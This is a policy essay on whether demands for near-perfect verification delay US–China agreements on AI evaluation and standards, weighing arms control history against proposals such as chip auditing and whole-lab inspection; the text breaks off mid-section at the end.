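# Demands for Perfect Verification as a Means of Delaying AI Evaluation and Standards Agreements

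## What verification is and why it is never complete

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. Governments have argued about it since the first proposals to control nuclear weapons in 1946. The same argument arises over agreements on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), whether between states or between states and the companies that develop AI. No set of checks catches every violation, so a government that dislikes an agreement can always ask for more proof. A government that wants an agreement may also have sound reasons to ask for it.

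Suppose two states are considering a rule about training runs, the long computations through which an AI model acquires its abilities. Each state would declare to the other every run on its territory that exceeds a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. One state offers to list its large data centres, share their electricity records and admit foreign inspectors. The other replies that the list covers only what the first state chose to include, and asks for proof that no undeclared run exists. No list, record or visit could provide that proof, although the request sounds only slightly stricter than the checks on offer.

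### What there is to verify

Monitoring means gathering evidence, such as readings from a data centre's electricity meter, and verification means deciding whether that evidence fits what the state declared. *Verification* (1985), written by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides arms control verification into stages. Instruments or inspectors collect data, technicians process the data into usable form, and analysts try to determine whether an event was a violation, usually with help from other sources. Political leaders then decide how much the event matters and how to respond. Professional judgement and politics weigh more heavily with each successive stage. Krass observes that people can usually agree on what the evidence shows but find it far harder to agree on what it means.

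Krass defines verification as the action of demonstrating compliance, and asks to whom it is demonstrated. For example, the Soviet Union's audience for showing that it was keeping the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) could have been the US president or the US Senate. In a 2024 paper on arms control in space, Michael Gleason, an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit organisation, defines verification more neutrally as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance or noncompliance. If the task is to demonstrate compliance, any remaining doubt looks like failure, whereas a judgement about compliance can be sound even if some doubt remains. The verification regime of the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons had a similarly modest purpose. According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, its designers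 meant it to build confidence in compliance and to provide transparency and cooperation.

In AI policy, an evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. A standard is a written specification of how developers must build, test or document an AI system. An agreement might require developers to test their models according to a standard, and an inspector might run an evaluation to check the results. Someone must still judge from the evidence whether the parties are keeping the agreement.

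That judgement can concern an actor's conduct, such as whether the state in the example declared the run. It can also concern a model's properties, such as whether the model can help an attacker break into computer networks. Testers can prove that it can by getting it to do so, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may not have found the way to draw it out. Finally, the judgement can concern a developer's procedures, such as whether the company carried out the required test before release. This question can be answered almost conclusively from records and witnesses, because the test is a single event at a known place. But the answer may also be the least useful of the three, since a company can faithfully carry out a poor test on a dangerous model.

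Negotiators have often settled for limiting what they could check. The SALT I agreement limited missile launchers rather than missiles or warheads, in part because of what the two sides could monitor (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A rule on declaring training runs would also rely on a proxy. States presumably care about what the finished models can do, but would regulate computation because they hope to be able to monitor it.

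### Proving a breach and proving that there is none

Inspectors can prove a breach by finding one undeclared training run above the threshold, but if they visit a thousand buildings and find nothing, there may still be a run in the next building. Krass's *The politics of verification*, published by SIPRI, makes the general point that a state can use evidence to prove non-compliance but not total compliance, because some violation may always have escaped notice.

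This asymmetry does not arise when an agreement covers a closed list, such as fifty named data centres on a given day, because inspectors can in principle check every item. It arises when an agreement covers undeclared runs anywhere, because nobody has a list of all the places where one might be. A clean record is still evidence of compliance, and it is stronger evidence if the checks had a good chance of catching a breach. But the parties cannot reduce the doubt to zero, and the doubt that remains after all the agreed checks is the agreement's residual uncertainty.

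Proving a breach is also harder in practice than in theory. The SALT II treaty of 1979 forbade the parties to change the throw-weight (roughly, the load a missile can carry) of an existing intercontinental missile by more than 5 per cent. Krass suggests that monitoring techniques at the time might have established a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. Some breaches are accidental or come from genuine disagreement about what the text means, and distinguishing these from cheating takes time. In the case of the INF treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, Gleason reports that the United States first raised its concerns with Russia in May 2013, judged Russia to be in violation in July 2014, declared a material breach in December 2018 and withdrew in August 2019.

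Inspectors who want to miss fewer breaches must accept more false alarms. Innocent events set off more sensitive instruments more often, and analysts need more money and expertise to weed out these alarms. SIPRI treats this trade-off as unavoidable. So anyone who demands that checks miss nothing is, in effect, also demanding more accusations, some of them false. Krass adds that where one side already presumes guilt, an accusation taints the accused even after it has cleared itself.

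More data do not necessarily settle whether a state is complying. Krass describes a scheme in which a state moves an agreed number of missile launchers among a much larger number of shelters. The state opens some shelters, chosen at random, to satellite view, and the other side counts the launchers it sees and calculates whether the count fits the permitted number. Krass reports that the same observations can statistically "confirm" both compliance and cheating, so an analyst who starts out expecting either one can find support for it.

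### Three schools

Krass sorts American views on how much of this doubt a government should accept into three schools, a division he took from a 1983 article by the analyst Glenn Buchan. The substantive school asks whether US intelligence would detect, early enough for the United States to respond, any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations used this test. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, argued that cheating on a scale small enough to stay hidden would bring no military gain worth the political risk, and that cheating on a useful scale would be detected.

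The legalistic school counts any departure from a treaty's text as a violation. Its members make two arguments that do not depend on the military value of a breach. A state's compliance with small provisions is a sign of whether it will keep the large ones, and a state may commit small violations to find out whether anyone will object. These are serious arguments, but acting on them requires monitors to watch far more, which leads to more false alarms. Krass also finds an inconsistency in how US officials applied the approach. They treated a treaty like a contract in which every clause is binding, but they dropped the presumption of innocence that goes with contracts in American law and assumed that the Soviet Union would probably try to cheat.

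The metaphysical school wants the other side to prove that it is hiding nothing. Evidence of good behaviour does not satisfy it, since a cheater might have planted that evidence. In the late 1950s, several Democratic politicians accused President Eisenhower, without hard evidence, of letting the Soviet Union build a large lead in long-range missiles. According to an account cited in SIPRI's chapter, Maxwell Taylor and John Kennedy took the lack of evidence of large deployments as a sign that they were imminent.

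The best-known expression of this outlook comes from Amrom Katz, who published a monograph on SALT verification in 1979: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass calls the sentence a tautology, a statement that is true by its wording alone. Anything successfully hidden has, by definition, not been found, so no evidence could count against the sentence. It would be true whether the Soviet Union had a thousand secret missiles or none, so a government cannot use it to judge how much hidden weaponry to expect or how much inspection to demand.

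Krass thinks that people repeat the sentence only to keep suspicion alive, which seems a little hard on Katz. *After SALT-2 Pact Can America Keep Tabs on Russian Violations?*, a press article on the monograph, presents it as advice that only a fool would be less cautious in judging whether the United States could police a new treaty. A related problem is real. An intelligence agency can count what it has found but not what it has missed, so a long list of successes does not show whether it catches nearly everything or one item in ten. The agency can partly address this by testing itself, for instance by having its own people hide something and seeing whether its analysts notice. No comparable test could answer the sentence itself, which is a tautology. Krass grants that trust can mislead as badly as suspicion, citing Stalin, who ignored plain signs of the German invasion in 1941 because he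 was sure that Hitler would not betray him.

Krass himself favours the substantive school, because he thinks its criterion is less exposed to ambiguity, false alarms and changes of political mood. But Brown's double bind depended on both sides in the Cold War already having so many weapons that a small secret addition changed little. Krass saw that the dispute over verification was really about whether small advantages matter. People who thought nuclear superiority brought political leverage even against an opponent able to retaliate tended to want stricter verification than people who thought such superiority useless. For an AI agreement, the equivalent question would be whether one undeclared training run could give a state an advantage worth having.

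The substantive school's standard amounts to adequate verification: inspectors must be able to detect a significant breach, one large enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement, in time for a response. Near-complete verification requires either that inspectors be able to detect practically every breach or that the inspected party show that there are none. Negotiators have good reason to distinguish these two versions of the stricter standard, because better instruments and wider access can bring inspectors closer to catching every breach but not to proving that none exists.

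### From "adequate" to "effective"

"Adequate" was an official American term before it became contested. Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it seemed less ambiguous.

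In the SALT II hearings, a senator uncomfortable with the word "adequate" asked Brown whether his wife would be suspicious if he told her he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative offered. The joke contained an argument, since the alternative to an imperfectly verified treaty was no treaty. Krass objected that the question confused a standard of behaviour with a standard for monitoring it. A government can insist that the other side keep every clause and still accept that its own instruments will not detect everything.

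The Reagan administration took up "effective" as its standard in the 1980s. Eugene Rostow, its first director of the arms control agency, explained that negotiators would no longer confine themselves to limits that satellites and other remote sensors could check. They would first choose limits that mattered strategically and then work out the measures needed to verify them. The checks would still have to reveal real threats in time, but they would also have to make ambiguous situations less likely. Krass placed the new policy somewhere between the legalistic and metaphysical schools, though he thought the change of word was little more than a way for the administration to mark its break with its predecessors. Public distrust gave it a reason to do so. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, the conservative research institute that had also issued Katz's monograph,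 cited a poll in which 65 per cent of respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

In practice, "effective" verification did not mean complete verification. In November 1987, the House Intelligence Committee released the results of a three-year study of US monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unequipped to Verify Some Cuts in Missiles, Report Warns* reported that the committee found gaps, including the large stocks of undeployed missiles that the INF treaty would cover. Reagan still signed the treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev weeks later.

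The word "effective" has stayed in use, with nearly the same meaning as the word it replaced. The US National Space Policy of 2020 calls for arms control measures to be "effectively verifiable". Gleason, writing in July 2024, stresses that US policy does not require perfect or foolproof verification. He explains that in past treaties the United States has taken "effective" to mean adequate to detect, in good time, noncompliance that might alter its relative strategic position. The Carter administration applied very nearly the same test to SALT II. Federal law also treats verifiability as a matter of degree, since the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on the extent to which the United States can verify the arms control agreements it has concluded.

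## The case for demanding near-complete verification

Advocates of stricter verification for an AI agreement fear that a rival could break the agreement unnoticed for a year or two and gain a lead that nobody could reverse. They therefore think inspectors must catch nearly every breach, and catch it early. When Harold Brown defended SALT II, he could assume that a small secret addition to a very large arsenal would change little, but these advocates reject that assumption for AI.

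### A lead that might be decisive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He expects advanced AI to amount to a country of 100 million geniuses, whom a government could assign ten million at a time to strategy, weapons research or intelligence.

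Such a lead might also sustain itself. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark consider a future in which AI systems design their own successors and only computing power limits the pace. They warn that anyone who continues while others pause "could inherit the lead".

Late detection worries people who hold this view because AI capabilities are growing quickly. Gordon Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If one state paused and another secretly kept up that pace, the cheater's models would handle tasks eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two. Task length is not the same as military power, and a hidden programme would probably grow more slowly than an open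 one, but inspectors would still have little time to find a breach.

A larger possible loss also raises the standard of proof. Suppose a government values a kept agreement at 1 unit and expects to lose 99 units if the other side cheats successfully. If *q* is the probability of successful cheating, signing makes sense only when (1 − *q*) × 1 is greater than *q* × 99, so *q* must be below 1 in 100. If the loss were 9 units, *q* would only have to be below 1 in 10. But both values are measured against having no agreement, in which case the rival can pursue the same lead openly. The more likely the rival is to win that open race, the less a failed agreement adds to the loss.

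The premise rests mostly on analogy and extrapolation. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Supporters of strict verification need not answer all of these questions, because even a modest chance of an irreversible loss could justify their caution.

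### Breaches that might stay hidden

A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, so a state could delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another elsewhere. Training a model takes far more equipment than storing one, but Favaro and Clark think that even training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, partly because the inputs have many ordinary uses. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors with access to the building or its chips might see more.

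Secrecy is also easier in some countries than in others. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. Bloomberg published the government's letter within days. A similar order from Beijing to a Chinese developer might never become public. China therefore learns a good deal about American compliance without inspections, while the United States would need intrusive checks to learn as much about China. American openness has limits, though. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what other work there remains secret.

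One argument for near-complete verification is that countries would not comply equally after signing an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that companies in the United States and allied countries would more or less obey the rules because domestic law backs treaties there. In China, they expect the Communist Party to make sure that nobody does. An agreement with weak checks would then slow American developers but not Chinese ones.

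Supporters can point to Beijing's record. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute that favours talks, concedes that Beijing complied poorly with a 2015 cybersecurity agreement, but treats this as a reason for vigilance rather than for refusing talks.

Together, these premises imply that a weakly verified agreement could be worse than none. The honest government slows its own work under such an agreement, and may watch its rival less closely, because it believes the rival has slowed down too. Without an agreement, both governments would at least know they were competing. Anthropic shares this fear, although it wants a coordinated slowdown to be possible. Favaro and Clark say verification would have to ensure that nobody could use the slowdown "to jump ahead in secret".

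### What two opponents of an agreement ask for

Neither of the two most direct American arguments against an AI agreement with China includes a demand for stricter verification. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Donald Trump's May 2026 meeting with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Chris McGuire wants the United States to take the steps in a different order. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department and later led AI policy towards China in Joe Biden's National Security Council.

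McGuire says that any agreement would be "impossible to verify", but he makes the claim in half a sentence and gives no technical explanation. His main argument is about incentives. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States and says that Beijing believes it can close the gap, so it will not accept limits that would stop it. He recalls that when the two governments held talks on AI in 2024, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on AI chips.

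To change this, he proposes tightening the controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. In the meantime, the two governments could hold a dialogue limited to safety. Beijing, feeling threatened by American AI, would eventually see limits on both sides as in its interest. He rejects loosening the controls and hoping that China behaves well. He also rejects waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which in his view gave American and Soviet leaders their sense of responsibility for preventing catastrophe.

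McGuire expects China to comply with such a later agreement because it would fear reprisal if superior American AI models detected cheating. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an agreement would be "impossible to verify". If better models could make detection likely enough to deter cheating, then verification is a matter of degree, and McGuire is relying on something close to the adequate standard. He also doesn't say how large the American lead should be before negotiations begin, so a government could follow his advice and keep postponing them.

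The order he proposes might not produce the result he wants either. The New Indian Express column describes a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI. In one case, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the column, this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when its supply of chips falls. A two-player model cannot settle how Beijing would behave, but this one suggests that a country's fear of American AI may not have the same effect as a fear of losing control of its own AI.

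After Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, McGuire said that dialogue could help build confidence, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He also thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose any agreement in a July 2026 article published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence research institute. They say Beijing favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They infer the intent to cheat from China's conduct under trade agreements and from German and Soviet treaty violations. They discuss China's July 2025 plan for global AI governance and Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, but they cite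 no Chinese source that shows such an intent. They want the United States to deny chips, cloud access, software and talent to China and its allies, and to develop its own AI as quickly as possible.

Dodge and Hochberg consider meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could count, and they say that computing time, weights and engineering talent are all hard to inspect. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing these claims, which Dodge and Hochberg disclose and say they then edited. Readers should not take the section as the findings of specialists in verification, though its origin does not make the claims wrong.

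Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal depends on governments being able to track some of the same things. To deny China advanced chips, including those "already in the wild", officials must know where the chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement is leaky and cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted chips. They could reply that export controls need not work perfectly, because even leaky controls slow a rival, whereas a leaky agreement slows the side that complies. This distinction is fair, but it concerns the consequences of failure and does not show that inspection is impossible.

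### Unproven tests in domestic law

A similar argument applies to domestic law. Before a legislature makes developers' duties depend on a test, someone should validate the test by showing that it measures the danger in question. Otherwise a company might have to hold back a safe model or win approval for a dangerous one.

Amodei made a version of this argument about the rules legislators were considering in 2023 and 2024. He says it was unclear then what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed legislation could have imposed pointless duties while missing the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Amodei adds that the company had the same problem with its own voluntary policy, where staff could spend most of their compliance effort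 on requirements that turned out to matter little.

By 2026 he wanted mandatory testing by outside evaluators for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He said he changed his position because the risks had become clear. He didn't cite any validation of the tests, so he had evidently stopped thinking that better tests had to come first.

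Others favour starting talks even while tests are weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI tests in both the United States and China as at an early stage and largely non-standardised, and concludes that the two governments should first discuss how to test for extreme risks. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump in September to seek common testing rules with China.

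Demanding too much assurance can also burden developers. In the later journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg criticise the June order to Anthropic, which supposedly followed a demonstration that users could get around the models' safeguards. They object that no leading language model could meet such a standard. The objection would apply equally to a treaty requiring a state to prove it had no hidden training runs.

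### If verification were perfect

Some of those who now call for strong verification would probably sign an agreement if an instrument could detect every undeclared training run anywhere in the world, immediately and without false alarms. For them, the lack of such verification is a real obstacle. Favaro and Clark say that Anthropic would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training, with verification as a key part because the parties do not trust each other.

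The instrument would not satisfy Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to stay ahead and expect China to join only arrangements that give it an advantage. McGuire would still want to widen the American lead first. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The instrument would largely meet that concern by showing whether those states had stopped too. It would not address his other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that he believes developers can build it safely.

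The belief that a hidden lead could be decisive supports strict verification, because even a small breach would then matter. But it can also undermine the agreement. In the Leuven model, according to the New Indian Express column, a larger prize for the winner shrinks the range of conditions in which any agreement is rational, and if the prize is large enough, both sides race even when each can see everything the other does. The ease of copying and hiding software supports strict verification only if some set of checks could cope with it. If Dodge and Hochberg are right that none could, demanding near-complete verification amounts to refusing an agreement.

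Unequal compliance is partly a problem of enforcement. Dodge and Hochberg's own example is the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to respond, so better inspections would have confirmed what they already knew. Distrust can even be a reason to oppose closer inspection. Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted in Semafor's *Can the US and China really talk AI?*, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and feared that talks would lead to theft of intellectual property. Inspections would involve more contact than talks, and so more of the risk he described.

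The case applies only to agreements in which each side gives something up in return for the other doing the same. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that either Washington or Beijing would accept a pause it could not confirm. He instead recommends crisis hotlines and human control over lethal force, because each state benefits from these whatever its rival does. MacCarthy and Schonander likewise want the US–China dialogue to be an exchange of safety methods, with no bargain to verify.

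People who see verification as the main obstacle to an agreement have a reason to start working on it now. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity for them. McGuire, Dodge and Hochberg propose no such work. All three openly give other reasons for opposing an agreement now, which better verification alone would not remove, so the omission is not a sign of bad faith.

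## The case for accepting adequate verification

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that the United States and China could verify a joint slowdown of AI development with existing methods. The two work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and are responding to people who say such a deal must wait for better technology.

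Sceptics argue that neither country would accept monitoring devices that leaked trade secrets, so the devices would have to be privacy-preserving, able to confirm a claim without revealing the secrets behind it. But they say no such device can yet withstand a determined government. China could extract the secret keys from the hardware or flip individual bits with a laser to disguise what its chips were doing. They conclude that a slowdown may have to wait for years of research.

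Some people who think the technology is not ready also want a slowdown. In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

However, AI could advance considerably during the wait. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete kept doubling at the rate Anthropic estimates, it would double nine times during three years of research, a 512-fold increase. The trend may not last that long, but anyone who cites the speed of AI progress as a reason for strict checks should also count it as a drawback of waiting for them.

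### Inspectors in place of better devices

The sceptics want checks that no one can cheat and that also protect secrets. Choussat and Khoja would give up much of the secrecy. Under what they call whole-lab inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk around the premises, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security, but could not operate anything.

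Much of the evidence inspectors would need already exists. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and that companies constantly save logs of their experiments. Inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and find out what they are for, while AI agents search the remaining records for possible violations.

With this access, an agreement could cover more than the size of training runs. For example, it might forbid AI systems to design their own successors without human direction. A company's work logs might show whether it was obeying that rule, which an electricity meter would not. Inspectors could also enforce limits on post-training, in which developers refine a model after its initial training, by measuring how much more capable the model became.

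Inspectors inside known companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. Choussat and Khoja would look for one by counting chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so auditors could compare production and sales records with the computing power that each state declares. These checks might miss a small project, but verification can be adequate without catching every one. Choussat and Khoja think the arrangement could hold for many years while the two countries develop the more sophisticated tools that sceptics want first.

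### What companies and states would give up

Choussat and Khoja say the scheme could be low-cost but give no figures. The loss of secrecy would be a greater burden than the expense. A company would have to let officials of a rival state read its research plans and its employees' messages. Each government would have to admit foreign inspectors to companies that may also work for its armed forces or intelligence services.

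Choussat and Khoja reply that the companies' secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and describe breakthroughs in company chat channels, and even a more careful company would struggle to keep out a foreign state's hackers and recruited insiders. This reply probably understates how much inspections would expose, since a spy who steals occasional files learns less than an inspector who can read everything. But it weakens the fear of a hidden, irreversible lead. If secrets leak as readily as they say, a cheating state's new methods would soon reach its rival, and a lasting lead would have to come from something else, such as a larger supply of chips.

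A critic may still object that the proposal only replaces an engineering problem with the problem of getting states to consent. The sceptics began by predicting that states would refuse checks that exposed their secrets, and whole-lab inspection would expose a great many. Choussat and Khoja accept that their plan depends on political will, which they expect to appear if advanced AI begins to destabilise society, for instance by causing mass unemployment or making weapons of mass destruction accessible to more people. They think China would have a strong incentive to agree if the United States then slowed its own companies and offered mutual audits.

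Neither government seemed close to that point in September 2026. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". China Central Television, the state broadcaster, asked whether Washington shouldn't first investigate its own companies and have third parties audit them.

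The Center, a US think tank that favours talks on slowing AI, argues that the two governments need self-interest rather than trust. It suggests that Beijing probably fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one, which would give China a reason to want inspectors in American companies. But it says American developers have every right to be vigilant about Chinese attempts to obtain their technology. Its proposals, which include a hotline and a working group, stop well short of mutual inspection.

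If either state refused access, Choussat and Khoja would fall back on export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers and cyberattacks on training runs. These measures might slow a rival, but they would not verify anything. Choussat and Khoja also warn that retaliatory sabotage could spiral into a wider conflict.

If the critic is right that consent is the real obstacle, research alone will not remove it. Governments that say they are waiting for technology could show they are serious by offering access now. Research could still help, because states would probably agree more readily to checks that revealed less.

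### What nuclear inspectors were allowed to see

Nuclear arms control provides the best evidence of what states will agree to. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) studied agreements to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

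In each group, Baker found no known major failure of the strongest system in wide use, although states have seldom seriously tested these systems. Several weaker predecessors did fail. The strong systems also leave doubts unresolved for long periods. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, reported that in 2021 it was still evaluating whether any undeclared nuclear material or activities existed in 60 of 132 states that had accepted its broadest inspection powers.

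Baker is cautiously optimistic about only one kind of AI rule, under which states would limit training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would rely on features built into those chips, such as an activity log that reveals tampering. Baker expects objections over secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent, but argues that states overcame comparable objections in the nuclear case.

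Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Precedents for nuclear inspection built up gradually. The IAEA at first inspected only research reactors, and governments would then have regarded unannounced visits as an unacceptable violation of their sovereignty. Such visits later became an important part of the agency's work.

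Baker says this optimism depends on two preparations and calls them "tall orders". Researchers must develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets or endangering national security. Governments must also set up an initial verification system, which can be incomplete as long as they can strengthen it quickly when the political will arises.

Choussat and Khoja say that a slowdown does not require privacy-preserving technology. They point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases and counted warheads, and infer that inspectors could check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But the nuclear record gives more support to Baker. Under New START, the hosts put soft covers over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Inspectors under the main missile treaties mostly counted and measured things at declared sites,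 and each treaty set a yearly quota of between 10 and 28 inspections. Reading an AI company's research records would be more like studying a warhead's blueprints than counting warheads.

The initial system is easier to reconcile with Choussat and Khoja's plan, since they too would start with simple methods and improve them later. Baker's history suggests that the system's legal powers would matter as much as its instruments. When the IAEA needed to search more widely in the 1990s, it found that its existing agreements already allowed it to take environmental samples and demand design information earlier, so it began doing both. Each state had to ratify the other new powers, which took years longer and still apply less widely. An AI agreement could therefore begin with declared data centres but authorise inspectors from the start to investigate other sites. Baker acknowledges the risk, which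 worried nuclear negotiators, that parties could also use such flexibility to weaken the system.

### Compared with no agreement

Harold Brown's answer to the senator, that adequacy would "depend upon the alternative offered", was consistent with official American guidance. SIPRI quotes a US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency list of factors for judging whether verification is adequate: how hostile the states are, how much risk a violation would pose, how easily the other side could respond, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. According to the Congressional Research Service, verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied an unattainable absolute. They graded their confidence on a scale from very low to high.

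A government that rejects an agreement remains uncertain about its rival. It can still use satellites and spies, as it could under an agreement, but it gives up any declarations and inspections the agreement would have provided. The 2002 Moscow Treaty on strategic weapons illustrates why such measures matter. It had no verification measures of its own, and the United States relied on those of the older START treaty. Baker reports that US intelligence did not think it could confidently verify Russian compliance for the period after START ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because nuclear arsenals are expensive to maintain.

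Some monitoring can exist without a treaty in force. Governments built a worldwide network of sensors for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has never taken effect, and the network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. But those sensors detect explosions from far away, and an AI training run produces no similar signal.

Suppose a government thinks its rival has a 20 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead in a race without an agreement. It also thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the rival would cheat on an agreement, and that inspectors would catch three in four attempts in time to stop them. Even if every missed attempt produced a decisive lead, the risk of one under the agreement would be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10 per cent, which is half the risk without an agreement.

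If the rival had only a 5 per cent chance of winning the open race, the same agreement would double the danger. A government that feels sure of winning therefore has less reason to accept imperfect checks, unless it also fears that the race would produce AI systems nobody can control.

Better checks would also make the rival less likely to cheat. The Federation of American Scientists (1982) quotes Brown as saying that "a somewhat less than even chance" of detection would probably seem too risky to a Soviet planner. But a government that expected a short period of cheating to win it a permanent lead in AI might accept more risk.

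### The danger of false confidence

The figures above do not account for the objection that weak verification can be worse than none because it makes the honest party complacent. If the honest government then stopped only one attempt in four, the danger under the agreement would be 0.4 × 0.75, or 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the open race.

Iraq is the best historical evidence for this view. Negotiators had designed the IAEA's early inspection agreements to cover declared facilities, and many apparently assumed that national intelligence agencies would find any secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the ones they had been inspecting. According to Baker, this gap seems to have emboldened several governments to run secret programmes.

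Baker doubts that states would usually mistake a weak verification system for a strong one, since experts scrutinise high-stakes verification closely. This answers the charge that weak verification makes states complacent better than it defends weak verification itself, because Baker also argues that weak checks deter less and tempt each state to cheat first in case the other does. In Iraq, though, governments were surprised even though it was no secret that inspectors visited only declared sites.

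Small violations could also mislead the honest party. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned of incremental violations that could alter the military balance. Adequate verification can address such violations only if inspectors keep a running total, so that ten small undeclared training runs count as one large breach.

Supporters of adequate verification can answer the objection only if governments do more than sign an agreement and wait for reports. Inspectors would have to state which places and activities they could not check. Each government would need to continue its own intelligence work and keep enough researchers and chips ready to resume development if the other side cheated. That readiness would make the agreement less restrictive, and the other side might see it as preparation to cheat.

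The IAEA's repairs after 1991 show that governments can strengthen a weak system, but they acted only after a war had exposed Iraq's programme. Baker faults the original negotiators for relying on fragile assumptions and for responding too slowly as risks changed. With AI, governments might discover a comparable failure only after the cheating state had gained its lead, so they would have to find and close gaps before they knew that anyone had used them.

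## The case against intrusive inspection

To find gaps in an AI agreement before anyone exploits them, inspectors would need access to places that a state has so far kept closed. The state may refuse even if it is keeping every promise, because an inspector who sees enough of a data centre to confirm compliance may also learn which machines the army uses, where equipment is short and how the company does its research. A demand for access can therefore be a threat in itself, whatever the government making it intends.

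### Why arms control is rare

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse inspection because it reveals too much. Two rivals could save the money they spend on arms by negotiating the outcome that an arms race would have given them anyway. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect.

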